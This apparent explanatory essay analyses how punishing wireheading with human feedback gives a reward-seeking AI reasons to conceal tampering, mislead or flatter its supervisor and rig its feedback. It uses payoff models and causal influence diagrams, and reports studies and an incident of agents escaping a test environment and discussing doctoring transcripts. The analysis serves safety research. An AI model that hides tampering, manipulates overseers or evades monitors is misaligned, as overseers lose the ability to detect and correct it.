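# Why punishing wireheading with human feedback can lead an AI to manipulate its feedback or its supervisors

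## What wireheading is and how human feedback would punish it

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means raising a measured reward by interfering with how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which researchers placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that switched on the current. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, some rats kept pressing the button until they died of hunger or thirst.

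An AI system that learns from a reward signal might find a way to trigger that signal directly, which is called wireheading. People could try to prevent this by watching for it and punishing it. But the punishment is also a signal, and it passes through a person's judgement and through hardware before it reaches the system. A system that pursues the signal may therefore gain by changing that person's judgement or the hardware.

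### Reward and the people who supply it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (here, any AI system that chooses actions) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The usual goal is to maximize the expected total reward over time.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the engineer's job into building an agent that is good at collecting reward and building a reward process that gives it suitable rewards. The reward process typically contains a reward function (a program that turns information about the world into a number), the sensors that feed this program, and often a way for the user to update it. They also distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the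 observed reward, which is the number the process actually gives the agent and the only one the agent learns from.

People can supply that number directly, as when an expert watches an action and marks it good or bad, or picks the best of several. This is slow, and training a large model takes far more judgments than people can give, so developers usually train a second system, a reward model, to predict what people would say. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores.

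The second step commonly relies on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The reward model predicts even odds between two answers with equal scores, and about an 88 per cent chance that a person will prefer an answer that leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. In the third step, the language model maximises its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The reward model scores the answers at that stage, so people don't need to read most of them.

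Developers no longer rely on human feedback alone. The November 2026 version of Lambert's account also covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a mathematics checker or a set of software tests computes the reward. Some developers also replace the human judges with AI judges. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods all train the agent against an imperfect substitute for what people want.

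### Armstrong's barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) asks what "wireheading" should mean when applied to a machine rather than a rat. He imagines an AI that controls the weather, has the task of increasing air pressure, and gets a reward for doing so.

An AI is wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter or alters the wire that runs into the counter. Armstrong also counts it as wireheading if the AI threatens the people who decide what to put on the wire, seizes all the world's barometers and sets them to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air.

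In Armstrong's next example, the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which really does raise the pressure. The people who wanted higher pressure presumably wanted pleasant weather, so the AI has failed them badly, but Armstrong does not count this as wireheading.

His definition depends on the size of what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving toward a goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" meant to measure the goal, and the channel therefore stops measuring it. A counter, a wire, a handful of officials and the air inside some domes are all tiny compared with the atmosphere. The carbon dioxide plan changes the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as the goal.

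Armstrong admits that the line between wireheading and other behavior is blurry. If the domes grow and merge until a single dome encloses the planet, at some point the AI is no longer wireheading, but nobody could say where that point is. Whether an AI is wireheading also depends on what its designer wanted. If people care only about the score in a contest, an AI that seizes the scoring system is doing its job. Armstrong's hardest case is *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the course. He leans toward saying this was not wireheading, because hitting targets was part of what the agent was supposed to do, but he thinks the same circling in a much richer game would be closer to wireheading.

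The supervisor, the person whose judgements supply the penalty, will have to decide unclear cases, so the penalty depends on that person's opinion as well as on facts about a circuit. People who supply feedback are also part of the measurement channel, and Armstrong's list of wireheading includes threatening officials. A penalty that covers only tampering with counters and wires would therefore miss some of the acts he calls wireheading.

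### Reward hacking without wireheading

Reward hacking is the broader term and means getting high reward in any unintended way, whether or not the agent interferes with the measurement. The carbon dioxide plan and the circling boat are both examples. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) distinguishes wireheading from ordinary reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure, but that quantity is a poor stand-in for what they wanted. In wireheading, the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed.

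Researchers use the term "reward tampering" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues list it among the near-synonyms of reward hacking, although their classification has a separate level for agents that alter tests, logs and tools. Everitt and colleagues don't count merely gaming a reward function as tampering. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) also treats direct manipulation of the reward channel separately.

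The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. A designer can address the carbon dioxide plan with a better reward function that accounts for what people breathe, but no reward function helps against an agent that can overwrite the function's output. Conversely, a penalty that perfectly deterred wireheading would make the carbon dioxide plan no less attractive to the agent.

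Africa and Ting also tested this contrast in a small experiment. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In one condition, the model answered and then graded itself between 0 and 1, and that grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. When Llama's own grade set its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward.

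Control of the reward explains only part of that inflation. On summaries, the self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so more than half of the gap looks like overconfidence. The researchers also set up the self-grading themselves. The result is therefore evidence of what training does once a model can set its own reward, but it doesn't show whether a model would find a way to gain that control itself.

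### The proposal

Developers could use human feedback to discourage wireheading in two ways. They could train the AI on examples, giving low reward when an AI manipulates its reward circuitry and high reward when it could do so but doesn't. Or they could monitor the AI as it works and have people punish any interference they catch.

Using human feedback to punish wireheading is appealing partly because developers already have the machinery for collecting human judgements and training on them. They also don't need a formal definition of wireheading, since a person can look at a case and recognise it. People have trained animals this way for a very long time. Bengio and colleagues (2025) draw that comparison in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* before they explain how an AI might tamper with its reward.

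*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes something similar on a larger scale. It describes agents whose reward comes from signals in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A neural network combines the signals, and the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the network over time to "identify and correct any misalignment". Silver and Sutton give the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward function long before the Earth's resources ran out, but add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

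Byrnes (2025) objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that if human feedback is part of the reward, the AI can potentially score higher by forcing people to give positive feedback. If distress signals count against it, it can score higher by modifying people so that they show less distress. Byrnes is reasoning from what such a reward function would favour, and he does not report a system that has done this. His objection requires only that the reward depends on what people express and that the AI can affect what they express. Using human feedback to punish wireheading meets the first condition by design.

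### A cleaning robot with a penalty button

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a fictional robot that cleans an office and earns reward when the office is free of messes. They pointed out that it might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. By Armstrong's test, disabling its vision is plainly wireheading, since a camera is a narrow channel. Covering the mess resembles putting the dome over the barometer, while hiding targets the people who supply the feedback.

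Suppose the robot earns one point for each mess it removes. Its camera spots the messes, and a program counts them and adds the points to a reward register. This is a place in a computer's memory where the training procedure reads the robot's reward. Every evening a supervisor inspects the floor and compares the register with a log of the day's work. If she concludes that the robot has raised the register by interfering with the count, she presses a penalty button, and the program subtracts a large number of points.

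Under these rules, the robot could tip over a bin and clean up the mess. This would be reward hacking, because the count would be accurate but the office would be no cleaner than before. Writing a higher number into the register would be wireheading, which the button is meant to punish.

An agent with wide abilities can change its reward directly, because the computer that stores the reward is an object in the same world as everything else. Suppose the robot's reward register is on a machine in a cupboard that the robot also cleans. The theory of reinforcement learning, as Bengio and colleagues note, assumes instead that the mechanism providing reward lies outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can get more reward only by changing the state of the world that the mechanism observes.

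The final assumption is that the robot picks whichever course of action it expects to leave the most points in the register. Some researchers doubt that training produces such agents, but the assumption is right for a first test of the penalty because such a robot will exploit any loophole in the design.

When the robot tampers with the register, the penalty reaches it only by way of a series of things:

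- the evidence, meaning the floor, the log and the number that the register displays
- the supervisor's attention, including whether she turns up at all and where she looks
- her judgement of what happened, of whether it counts as interference, and of whether it deserves a press
- the button, and the wire that runs from it
- the program that turns a press into a subtraction
- in a version with a reward model, the stored record of her past verdicts and the model that has learned from them
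- the register, where the penalty finally lands

The register is last on this list, although it is also what the penalty is meant to protect. A robot that can write a higher number there can restore the points that a button press takes away. The supervisor is a newer target. Before anyone installed the button, her opinion had no effect on the robot's points, so the robot had no reason to influence what she noticed or believed. Now many points depend on her opinion.

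## Working out what the penalty makes profitable

How many points depend on the supervisor's opinion follows from four numbers. An honest day's work earns the robot T points. A hack, meaning here an act of wireheading, earns H points if nobody notices. If the supervisor does notice, she presses the button, and the program cancels the forged points and subtracts a further P. The detection probability, d, is the chance that she notices the hack and punishes it. On average, a hack pays

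(1 − d)H − dP

and it beats honest work whenever

d < (H − T) / (H + P).

If T is 10, H is 100 and P is 1,000, the robot gains by hacking when the detection probability d is below 90/1,100, or about 8.2 per cent. If the robot raises the register but leaves the day's log unchanged, d might be 0.9. The hack is then worth 10 − 900 = −890 points, so the robot is far better off cleaning. If it also rewrites the log to match, and d falls to 0.05, the hack is worth 95 − 50 = 45 points, more than the robot would earn from four days of cleaning.

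A bigger penalty deters only robots that can't hide the hack well enough. Doubling P to 2,000 makes the concealed hack worth −5, so a robot that can't hide it any better will go back to work. But a robot that can bring d down to 0.001 still expects 97.9 points from the hack, so the button has almost no effect on its choice.

| Type of hack | Value when P = 1,000 | Value when P = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
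| Crude (d = 0.9) | −890 | −1,790 |
| Concealed (d = 0.05) | 45 | −5 |
| Nearly invisible (d = 0.001) | 98.9 | 97.9 |

For any fixed d above zero, honest work becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds ((1 − d)H − T)/d. This threshold is 1,700 points when d is 0.05 and 89,900 points when d is 0.001. A penalty of any size has no effect when d is zero.

A detection rate of 8.2 per cent is far from perfect, so this can look encouraging. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similarly encouraging conclusion from a model in which an AI agent may submit misleading reports and an auditor sometimes checks them. The agent gains V if a misleading report succeeds and loses L if the auditor catches it. It does better by being honest when the detection probability times (V + L) exceeds V minus the extra effort a misleading report takes. (The paper's printed condition adds that effort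 instead of subtracting it, which contradicts the payoffs it starts from.) Random, imperfect checks can therefore be enough, provided that the agent has little influence over how likely they are to catch it.

### The value of going unnoticed

The robot can lower the probability of detection, which depends on the evidence, the supervisor's attention and her judgement. It works in the same building as the supervisor and the evidence, so it can influence all three.

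Suppose the robot has already tampered with the register and the supervisor will arrive at six. Rearranging the payoff gives H − d(H + P), so each percentage point the robot takes off d is worth (H + P)/100. That is 11 points with a penalty of 1,000, slightly more than the robot earns for a full day's cleaning, and 21 points with a penalty of 2,000. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.05 before she arrives is worth 935 points under the smaller penalty and 1,785 under the larger one. The gain is the same whether the robot lowers d by altering the log, by starting a distraction on another floor, or by persuading her that the register often shows odd numbers and that she shouldn't worry about it.

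If detection had no consequences, reducing the chance of it would be worth nothing to the robot. If the program only cancelled the forged points, each percentage point of reduction would be worth one point. With the added penalty of 1,000, each is worth eleven points.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, finds the same multiplier in a model of training. He compares overt cheating with concealed cheating, which takes the agent extra effort c. If a monitor withholds the reward whenever it detects cheating, concealment is worthwhile for the agent when it lowers the probability of detection by more than c. Adding a fine of φ times the reward multiplies the benefit of concealment by 1 + φ.

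Hochberg's agent doesn't have to plan. Actions that earn more reward than average become more frequent during training, much as fitter variants spread in a population, and concealed cheating spreads if it earns the most. This matters because researchers disagree about whether trained systems plan for reward at all. Hochberg also points out that the change may be hard to see from outside. Concealed cheating takes longer to overtake overt cheating if it starts out rare, so the penalty may seem to work for some time. When concealed cheating takes over, the monitor raises fewer flags, and the developer may take this as a sign of success.

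Economists who study law enforcement have found a similar problem with human offenders. When fines cost little to impose and detection is expensive, higher fines can save money on inspectors. But Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best policy when offenders can put effort into avoiding detection, because higher fines lead them to put in more. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled price-fixing companies and found that a higher fine could lead to a larger overcharge instead of fewer cartels. Their result holds only where a leniency programme is in force, so it doesn't carry over directly to a robot with a button.

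A larger penalty can sometimes help, by deterring a robot that has not yet hacked. Unlike a robot that has already hacked, this one has to count the points it would lose by hiding the hack. With P at 1,000, the concealed hack beats honest work by 35 points before that loss is subtracted, so the robot will choose it only if hiding loses fewer than 35 points. With P at 2,000, the robot won't choose it, however few points hiding would lose.

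The nearly invisible hack, by contrast, beats honest work by 88.9 points under the smaller penalty and by 87.9 under the larger, so adding 1,000 points to the penalty reduces its advantage by only one point. Raising the penalty makes hacks unprofitable when the supervisor has a fair chance of catching them, but the ones she would almost never see remain profitable.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents sometimes try to tamper with the evidence when they expect a check. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software vulnerabilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hochberg, agents wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would audit their transcripts, and they discussed ways to doctor the record. They disguised some of their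 commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Hochberg adds that the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor had taught the agents concealment.

### When the supervisor accuses an honest robot

The supervisor may also wrongly conclude that an honest robot has tampered with the register. Suppose she does so on a fraction f of days, with f equal to 2 per cent. Honest work then earns T − fP points a day on average, which at a penalty of 1,000 is 10 − 20 = −10. A robot that stayed in its charging dock and drew no suspicion would do better.

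This gives the robot a reason to influence the supervisor even if it never wireheads. Reducing f to zero would earn it 20 points a day, twice what it earns from cleaning. Some ways to reduce f are harmless and even welcome, such as keeping a clearer log, but flattering the supervisor or teaching her to distrust an accurate instrument may earn it just as many points.

False accusations also undo some of the deterrent effect of a larger penalty. Doubling P to 2,000 had made the concealed hack worth −5, against 10 for honest work. With a 2 per cent rate of false accusation, honest work at that penalty is worth 10 − 40 = −30, so the hack is the better choice again. The penalty now has to exceed ((1 − d)H − T)/(d − f), or about 2,833 points, to make honest work the better choice, and at that level the robot loses an average of about 47 points per honest day.

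If f is as high as d, no penalty is large enough to deter the concealed hack. Hochberg derives a corresponding condition for training: on tasks that the agent can't solve honestly, a fine can remove otherwise profitable concealed cheating only if the monitor flags that cheating more often than it flags honest behaviour. In his worked example, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. The required size depends on how often the monitor catches concealed cheating, which the developer can't learn from the monitor's flags alone because they don't include the cases it missed.

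### Acts that nobody thought to list

So far we have assumed that the supervisor recognizes a hack when she sees one. In practice she needs some idea of what to look for, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski has argued that nobody can write a complete list in advance.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes a system that learns to build bridges. Its developers train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) to recognise successful bridge-building, and the system pursues whatever the classifier accepts. The system could then satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The developers can add a negative example in which someone puts a television in front of the camera, but there will be other tricks, and they can't anticipate them all. The problem is worse if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier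 stays the same.

Demski thinks punishing an agent for interfering with its reward circuits fails for the same reason, since the agent keeps getting smarter but the circuit doesn't improve. If people operate the reward button instead, they have to recognise any attempt to interfere with the hardware, take over the button, or manipulate them.

In the office, the supervisor might start with a list that covers writing to the register, editing the log and blocking the camera. Months later, the robot has learned that she skips her inspection whenever a visitor arrives, and it has access to the calendar. Inviting a visitor isn't on the list. Even if she sees the invitation, she has no reason to press the button.

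Manipulation is the hardest of these acts to catch because it targets the judgement the supervisor would use to catch it. She can compare the register with the log if she suspects an error, but she won't look if the robot has persuaded her that the register is fine. Better instruments would help her detect hardware tampering, but she couldn't use them to check whether she came to trust the robot for good reasons.

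Demski distinguishes two problems. The "easy problem of wireheading" is to stop an agent from altering its own reward mechanism. The "hard problem of wireheading" is to get an agent to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy. He calls the first problem easy because a design change can remove the incentive, as in an observation-utility agent, which scores plans with its current utility function. He knows of no equally clean solution to the hard problem. Punishing wireheading with human feedback is meant to solve the easy problem, but it introduces the hard one, because the penalty works only as long as the agent doesn't manipulate the human giving the feedback.

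Demski later applied the point to training an AI on examples of systems that do and don't manipulate their reward circuitry. An AI could learn from these examples to leave the circuitry alone without learning not to manipulate its supervisor. The developer could add examples of manipulating people, but someone would have to recognise such manipulation well enough to label it.

Other researchers had noticed parts of this problem earlier. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that wireheading is especially worrying when a human is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. In the same paper, they doubted that designers could identify and penalise every kind of damage a robot might do on the way to its goal, which is the problem of the incomplete list in a different setting. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's influence on how people train or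 update its reward function "feedback tampering". They treat it as closely related to wireheading, since both change the implemented reward function in ways the designer did not want.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) raise the same limit in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which compares training on final answers with training on individual reasoning steps. They consider watching for sequences of actions that lead to tampering and penalising them, but object that this "only scales to tampering we can detect". They ask how anyone would determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences. Decisions that look innocuous individually may have a large effect together, and a developer who keeps patching the measure may fix the most noticeable problems without removing their causes. Their experiments did not test any of this, because maths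 word problems give a model little opportunity to tamper.

### Can an agent learn the general rule?

A natural reply to Demski is that the list doesn't have to be complete. People who learn not to steal bicycles don't usually need a separate lesson about scooters, and an AI might likewise generalise from the acts that people punish to a broad dislike of tampering.

In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) thinks this is unlikely for a powerful agent whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Some violations will go unnoticed and earn reward, so the rule "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" fits the agent's experience better than "follow the rules", even though it is more complicated. He notes that a game-playing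 system can learn a similar exception in Pac-Man, where touching the ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

Developers might try to close this gap with honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that they set up and monitor. Byrnes recommends using them as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught trying to escape several times. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will leave, because he learned from earlier punishments which escapes fail but still wants to be free.

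The prisoner wanted freedom before anybody punished him, and the comparison assumes that an AI would likewise have a motive to tamper before it is penalized. That assumption is disputed. An AI that meets the penalty early in training, before it has any settled aim that tampering would serve, might be more like a child who grows up never thinking of theft as an option. Byrnes's argument is much stronger for an agent that already cares about its reward, as the agent in the payoff model does.

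Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Byrnes's essay. Byrnes had dismissed using AI assistants as monitors partly because they would be imperfect. Shah answered that overseers only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is still hard but much easier than being perfect. Byrnes replied that he was only making a claim about what the AI would want to do if it were confident of escaping notice, not predicting that it would ever be that confident.

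On deterrence alone, the arithmetic supports Shah. With a penalty of 1,000 and no false accusations, the supervisor needs to catch a little over 8 per cent of hacks to deter the agent. That rate has to hold for the kind of hack the agent would choose, and a capable agent will choose the kind she is worst at catching. An average detection rate of 60 per cent across a set of test cases is weak evidence that she catches enough of that kind.

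### When a penalty deters

A penalty works against a reward-seeking agent if the detection probability stays above the threshold for every hack within the agent's reach, after allowing for the effort the hack takes. Some real cases meet this condition, usually because tampering leaves a trace that a program can find.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One held the numbers, the target and a space for the model's solution, and the other held a test that checked the solution. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on worked solutions of which about 1.2 per cent cheated. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it cheated in 96 per cent of cases. With a penalty,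 cheating stayed near zero and the models kept getting better at the puzzle. The models had no person to mislead, and d was close to 1 for the tampering available because comparing a file with the original shows whether it has changed.

The size of the penalty mattered in *HACKTRACE* (2026), which trained models to write code while a monitor estimated the probability that they were taking a shortcut. A solution earned 1 if it passed the visible tests and 0 if it failed, minus λ times the monitor's score, which ran from 0 to 1. If λ is 1 or less, a shortcut that passes the tests still earns at least 0 even if the monitor is certain of it, and 0 is what an honest failure earns. At λ = 1, cheating remained at 30 to 39 per cent after 120 training steps, depending on the monitor. At λ = 10, a larger model ended with no cheating on the held-out problems, while the same model trained without a penalty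 cheated in about 96 per cent of its passing solutions.

The quality of the monitor also mattered. One version of the penalty relied on word frequencies in the code, and the model learned to evade it by changing its wording. A detector that used a broader set of features held up for 240 steps, with 1.2 per cent cheating. These are good results for penalties, but the models could change only what they wrote, and couldn't retrain the monitor or talk to the people who had built it.

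An agent with limited abilities is also easier to deter. A robot that can't model its supervisor can't plan to mislead her, and its range of hacks may be small enough for her to know them all. Byrnes accepts that this works in principle but doubts that an AI could be so limited and still be capable enough to protect the world from more powerful AIs. A cleaning robot doesn't have to meet that standard. Abilities also grow, so a penalty that was adequate for last year's agent has to be tested again on this year's. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize deliberately planted vulnerabilities and avoid them while doing harm that is harder to notice.

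Deterrence is also possible if influence loses the robot enough points. At a penalty of 2,000, the nearly invisible hack beats honest work by 87.9 points, so the robot won't choose it if getting d down to 0.001 loses more points than that. A designer can make d harder to lower by keeping the log on a machine the robot can't reach, or by having several people inspect the office independently, so that the robot would have to mislead all of them.

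A designer can also change T and H in the threshold formula, not just P. Honest work earns little reward when the task is impossible. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board. In one of Hochberg's worked examples, simply withholding the reward for detected cheating restores honest effort only on tasks that the agent thinks have less than an 8 per cent chance of being impossible. He suggests rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task can't be solved, which gives them a better option than cheating. He also considers removing the reward for cheating altogether, for instance by repairing the flaw that it exploits, so that agents gain nothing by concealing it. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so this remedy,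 like the penalty, can miss cheating that they haven't noticed.

To judge a penalty already in use, he proposes a second monitor that isn't used in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep. If both monitors are equally good at spotting overt cheating but the second is better at spotting concealed cheating, a growing gap between the number of cases each one catches is a sign that the model has moved from overt to concealed cheating.

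This argument assumes that an agent responds to the prospect of punishment, and current models differ in how much they do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applied ideas from criminology to cheating by language models and included a cue meant to deter it. The DeepSeek and Qwen models did not respond to the cue, while cheating by Kimi K3 fell from 95 to 43 per cent. The study suggests building safeguards into the environment instead of stating them in the instructions.

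The judgement is harder still because an agent may delay tampering. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that expects people to shut it down if they discover it tampering. Its best plan is to behave well until it has enough power to tamper without interference. In the payoff model, d is high today, but the agent expects it to be low later. Until then, the supervisor's records would look the same as those for an agent that the penalty had permanently deterred, because both agents would clean the office every day.

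## Listing the routes from the agent to its feedback

If a robot that is waiting for its chance leaves the same records as one that the penalty has deterred, designers can't judge the penalty from the records alone. They need to find out, before the robot starts work, which parts of its setup it could benefit from changing. One way is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs that shows an agent's incentives.

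### How to read a causal influence diagram

The graph's nodes are variables, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farm where the season affects both the rainfall and how long a sprinkler runs, and the rain and the sprinkler both affect how slippery the pavement is. A farmer who turns the sprinkler on by hand changes the pavement but not the season, because effects only follow the direction of the arrows. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as season → rain → slippery pavement.

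An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node, drawn as a circle, stands for something that happens in the world, such as rain. A decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A payoff node, drawn as a diamond, is a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and if there are several, it maximises their sum. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses.

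Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a rule for diagrams with one decision. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if there is a directed path

decision → … → X → … → payoff.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and whose payoff comes from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the opinions lie on a path from the system's decision to its payoff. The system may gain by stirring up strong emotions if that makes the user's clicks easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but no path leads from the decision to them, so the system can't change them.

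The formal definition imagines changing X and nothing else. Let U be the payoff when the agent follows its best policy, and let X_a be the value that X would have had if the agent had taken some other action a. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for some a,

E[U with X set to X_a] ≠ E[U].

If several policies are equally good, this has to hold for all of them. In the office example, let X be how suspicious the supervisor is when she arrives to inspect a register that the robot has already raised. In the earlier payoff model, a lower chance of detection raised the robot's expected score even if nothing else changed, so the robot has an incentive to control her suspicion.

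Without a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, though the numbers in the actual system might not. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a designer still needs to calculate payoffs and detection probabilities. The rule leaves out side effects that the agent has no incentive to cause, such as the robot wearing out a carpet that doesn't affect its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same kind of path to decide which outcomes an agent can bring about intentionally.

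Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering adds a refinement for agents that make more than one decision, as most do. If every path from a variable to the payoff runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from the variable only by learning something from it. The robot's memory of where the mess is might be such a variable, because a false memory would earn it no points and would send it to the wrong room. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same distinction between information and control, using a fitness tracker as its example. The agent has an incentive to learn about the step count and the tracker's firmware, and an incentive to control the user's physical activity.

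Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has a "tampering incentive" on a variable if it can both influence the variable and gain by controlling it, beyond any gain in information. By this definition, the robot has a tampering incentive even on the office floor, since it gains by making the floor cleaner. The designer has to decide which variables the agent should control and which it should leave alone, because the diagram doesn't show this.

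### Diamonds, rocks and three kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the main routes with a grid world, a simple simulated floor of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and doesn't want rocks there. At each step, the reward is

θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area),

where θ_d starts at 1 and θ_r at −1. These two numbers, the reward parameters, are stored on two tiles in the grid. When the agent steps on a tile, the parameter there flips between 1 and −1.

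A goal area with one diamond and one rock is worth 0 at first. After the agent steps on the rock tile, the same goal area is worth 2. The agent therefore earns the most by flipping that parameter and then filling the goal area with everything it can find. Two paths lead from its action to its reward:

- action → rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → reward parameters → reward

The user wants the agent to use the path through the rocks and diamonds. The path through the parameters gives it an incentive for *reward-function tampering*, which means changing the rule that calculates reward from the state of the world. An agent that does this changes its objective to fit the world as it is, instead of working toward the objective it was given.

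The tiles represent the computer that runs a real robot's reward program. Everitt and colleagues imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in a computer's memory that rises and falls with its reward. The administrator sets the variable far above its normal range, then starts encrypting the whole system with its own key so that nobody can lower the variable again.

In another version of the grid, the agent can't change the parameters, but the reward depends only on what the agent sees in the nine squares on and around it. Two tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view, like a picture taped to a camera. The agent can fill all nine squares with fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the reward without moving a real diamond. This is *input tampering*, and its path is action → view → reward.

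In this version, the agent finds its way using the same camera view as the reward program, so it would do well to memorise the route before covering the camera. Its need to see gives it some reason to keep the view accurate. If the reward program has a separate camera, nothing stops the agent from blinding that camera completely.

The third version brings in people. The user may like or dislike diamonds, and may like or dislike rocks, and the agent has to ask which. An expert in one part of the grid gives the correct answer. A fool in another part is happy with anything, so he says that both are good. The reward model treats either answer as true. If the user dislikes both, an agent that has asked the expert can do no better than leave the goal area empty and score zero, while an agent that has asked the fool scores a point for everything it brings. The path is

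action → feedback → reward parameters → reward,

and using it to get more favourable feedback is *feedback tampering*. Researchers call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's own actions can shift, in expectation, which goal it will conclude it has.

Everitt and colleagues work through a simplified case. The user wants diamonds, the expert has already said so, and the agent has two actions left. A search for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while a search for a rock always succeeds. Two searches for diamonds earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. The agent can instead ask the fool, who in this version always says "rock". Asking earns nothing, but the agent can then search for a rock and earn 1 point. The agent therefore prefers to ask the fool, and the user gets no diamonds.

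The preference depends on how many actions the agent has left. With one left, asking the fool would leave no time to collect anything, so the agent would search for a diamond. With ten left, asking the fool would earn 9 points, compared with 2.5 for honest searching. Influencing feedback takes effort once and can increase reward at every later step, so an agent trained to care about reward far into the future has more to gain from it.

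Tom Everitt has moved away from the word "wireheading" in favor of naming the part that the agent tampers with. People can understand "reward-function tampering" and see how it differs from tampering with observations without a full definition. He also matches Demski's easy problem of wireheading with reward-function tampering, and the hard problem with feedback tampering.

Input tampering doesn't fit neatly into either. Demski has suggested that it has an easy part and a hard part of its own. An agent with a good model of the world would know that a picture taped to its camera isn't a diamond, and designers could base its reward on what it knows. But no model of the world is perfect, so a different trick might still fool the agent.

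### Drawing the office

Which of these routes exist depends on where the reward comes from. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, separate agents with a preprogrammed reward function from those whose reward comes directly from a person, and from those that learn a reward function from people as they go along. Before anyone installed the penalty button, the cleaning robot had a preprogrammed reward:

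action → floor → camera → count → register.

The button adds a second path:

action → floor and log → what she sees → what she believes → her verdict → button → register.

Her verdict also depends on her values, which a robot that works beside her every day may be able to influence. If the developers also train a reward model on her past verdicts, the path has another branch through the stored verdicts and the model.

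The table below goes through the equipment. In each case, a penalty that looks sensible would miss the tampering.

| Part | What tampering might look like | What would reveal it | A penalty that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
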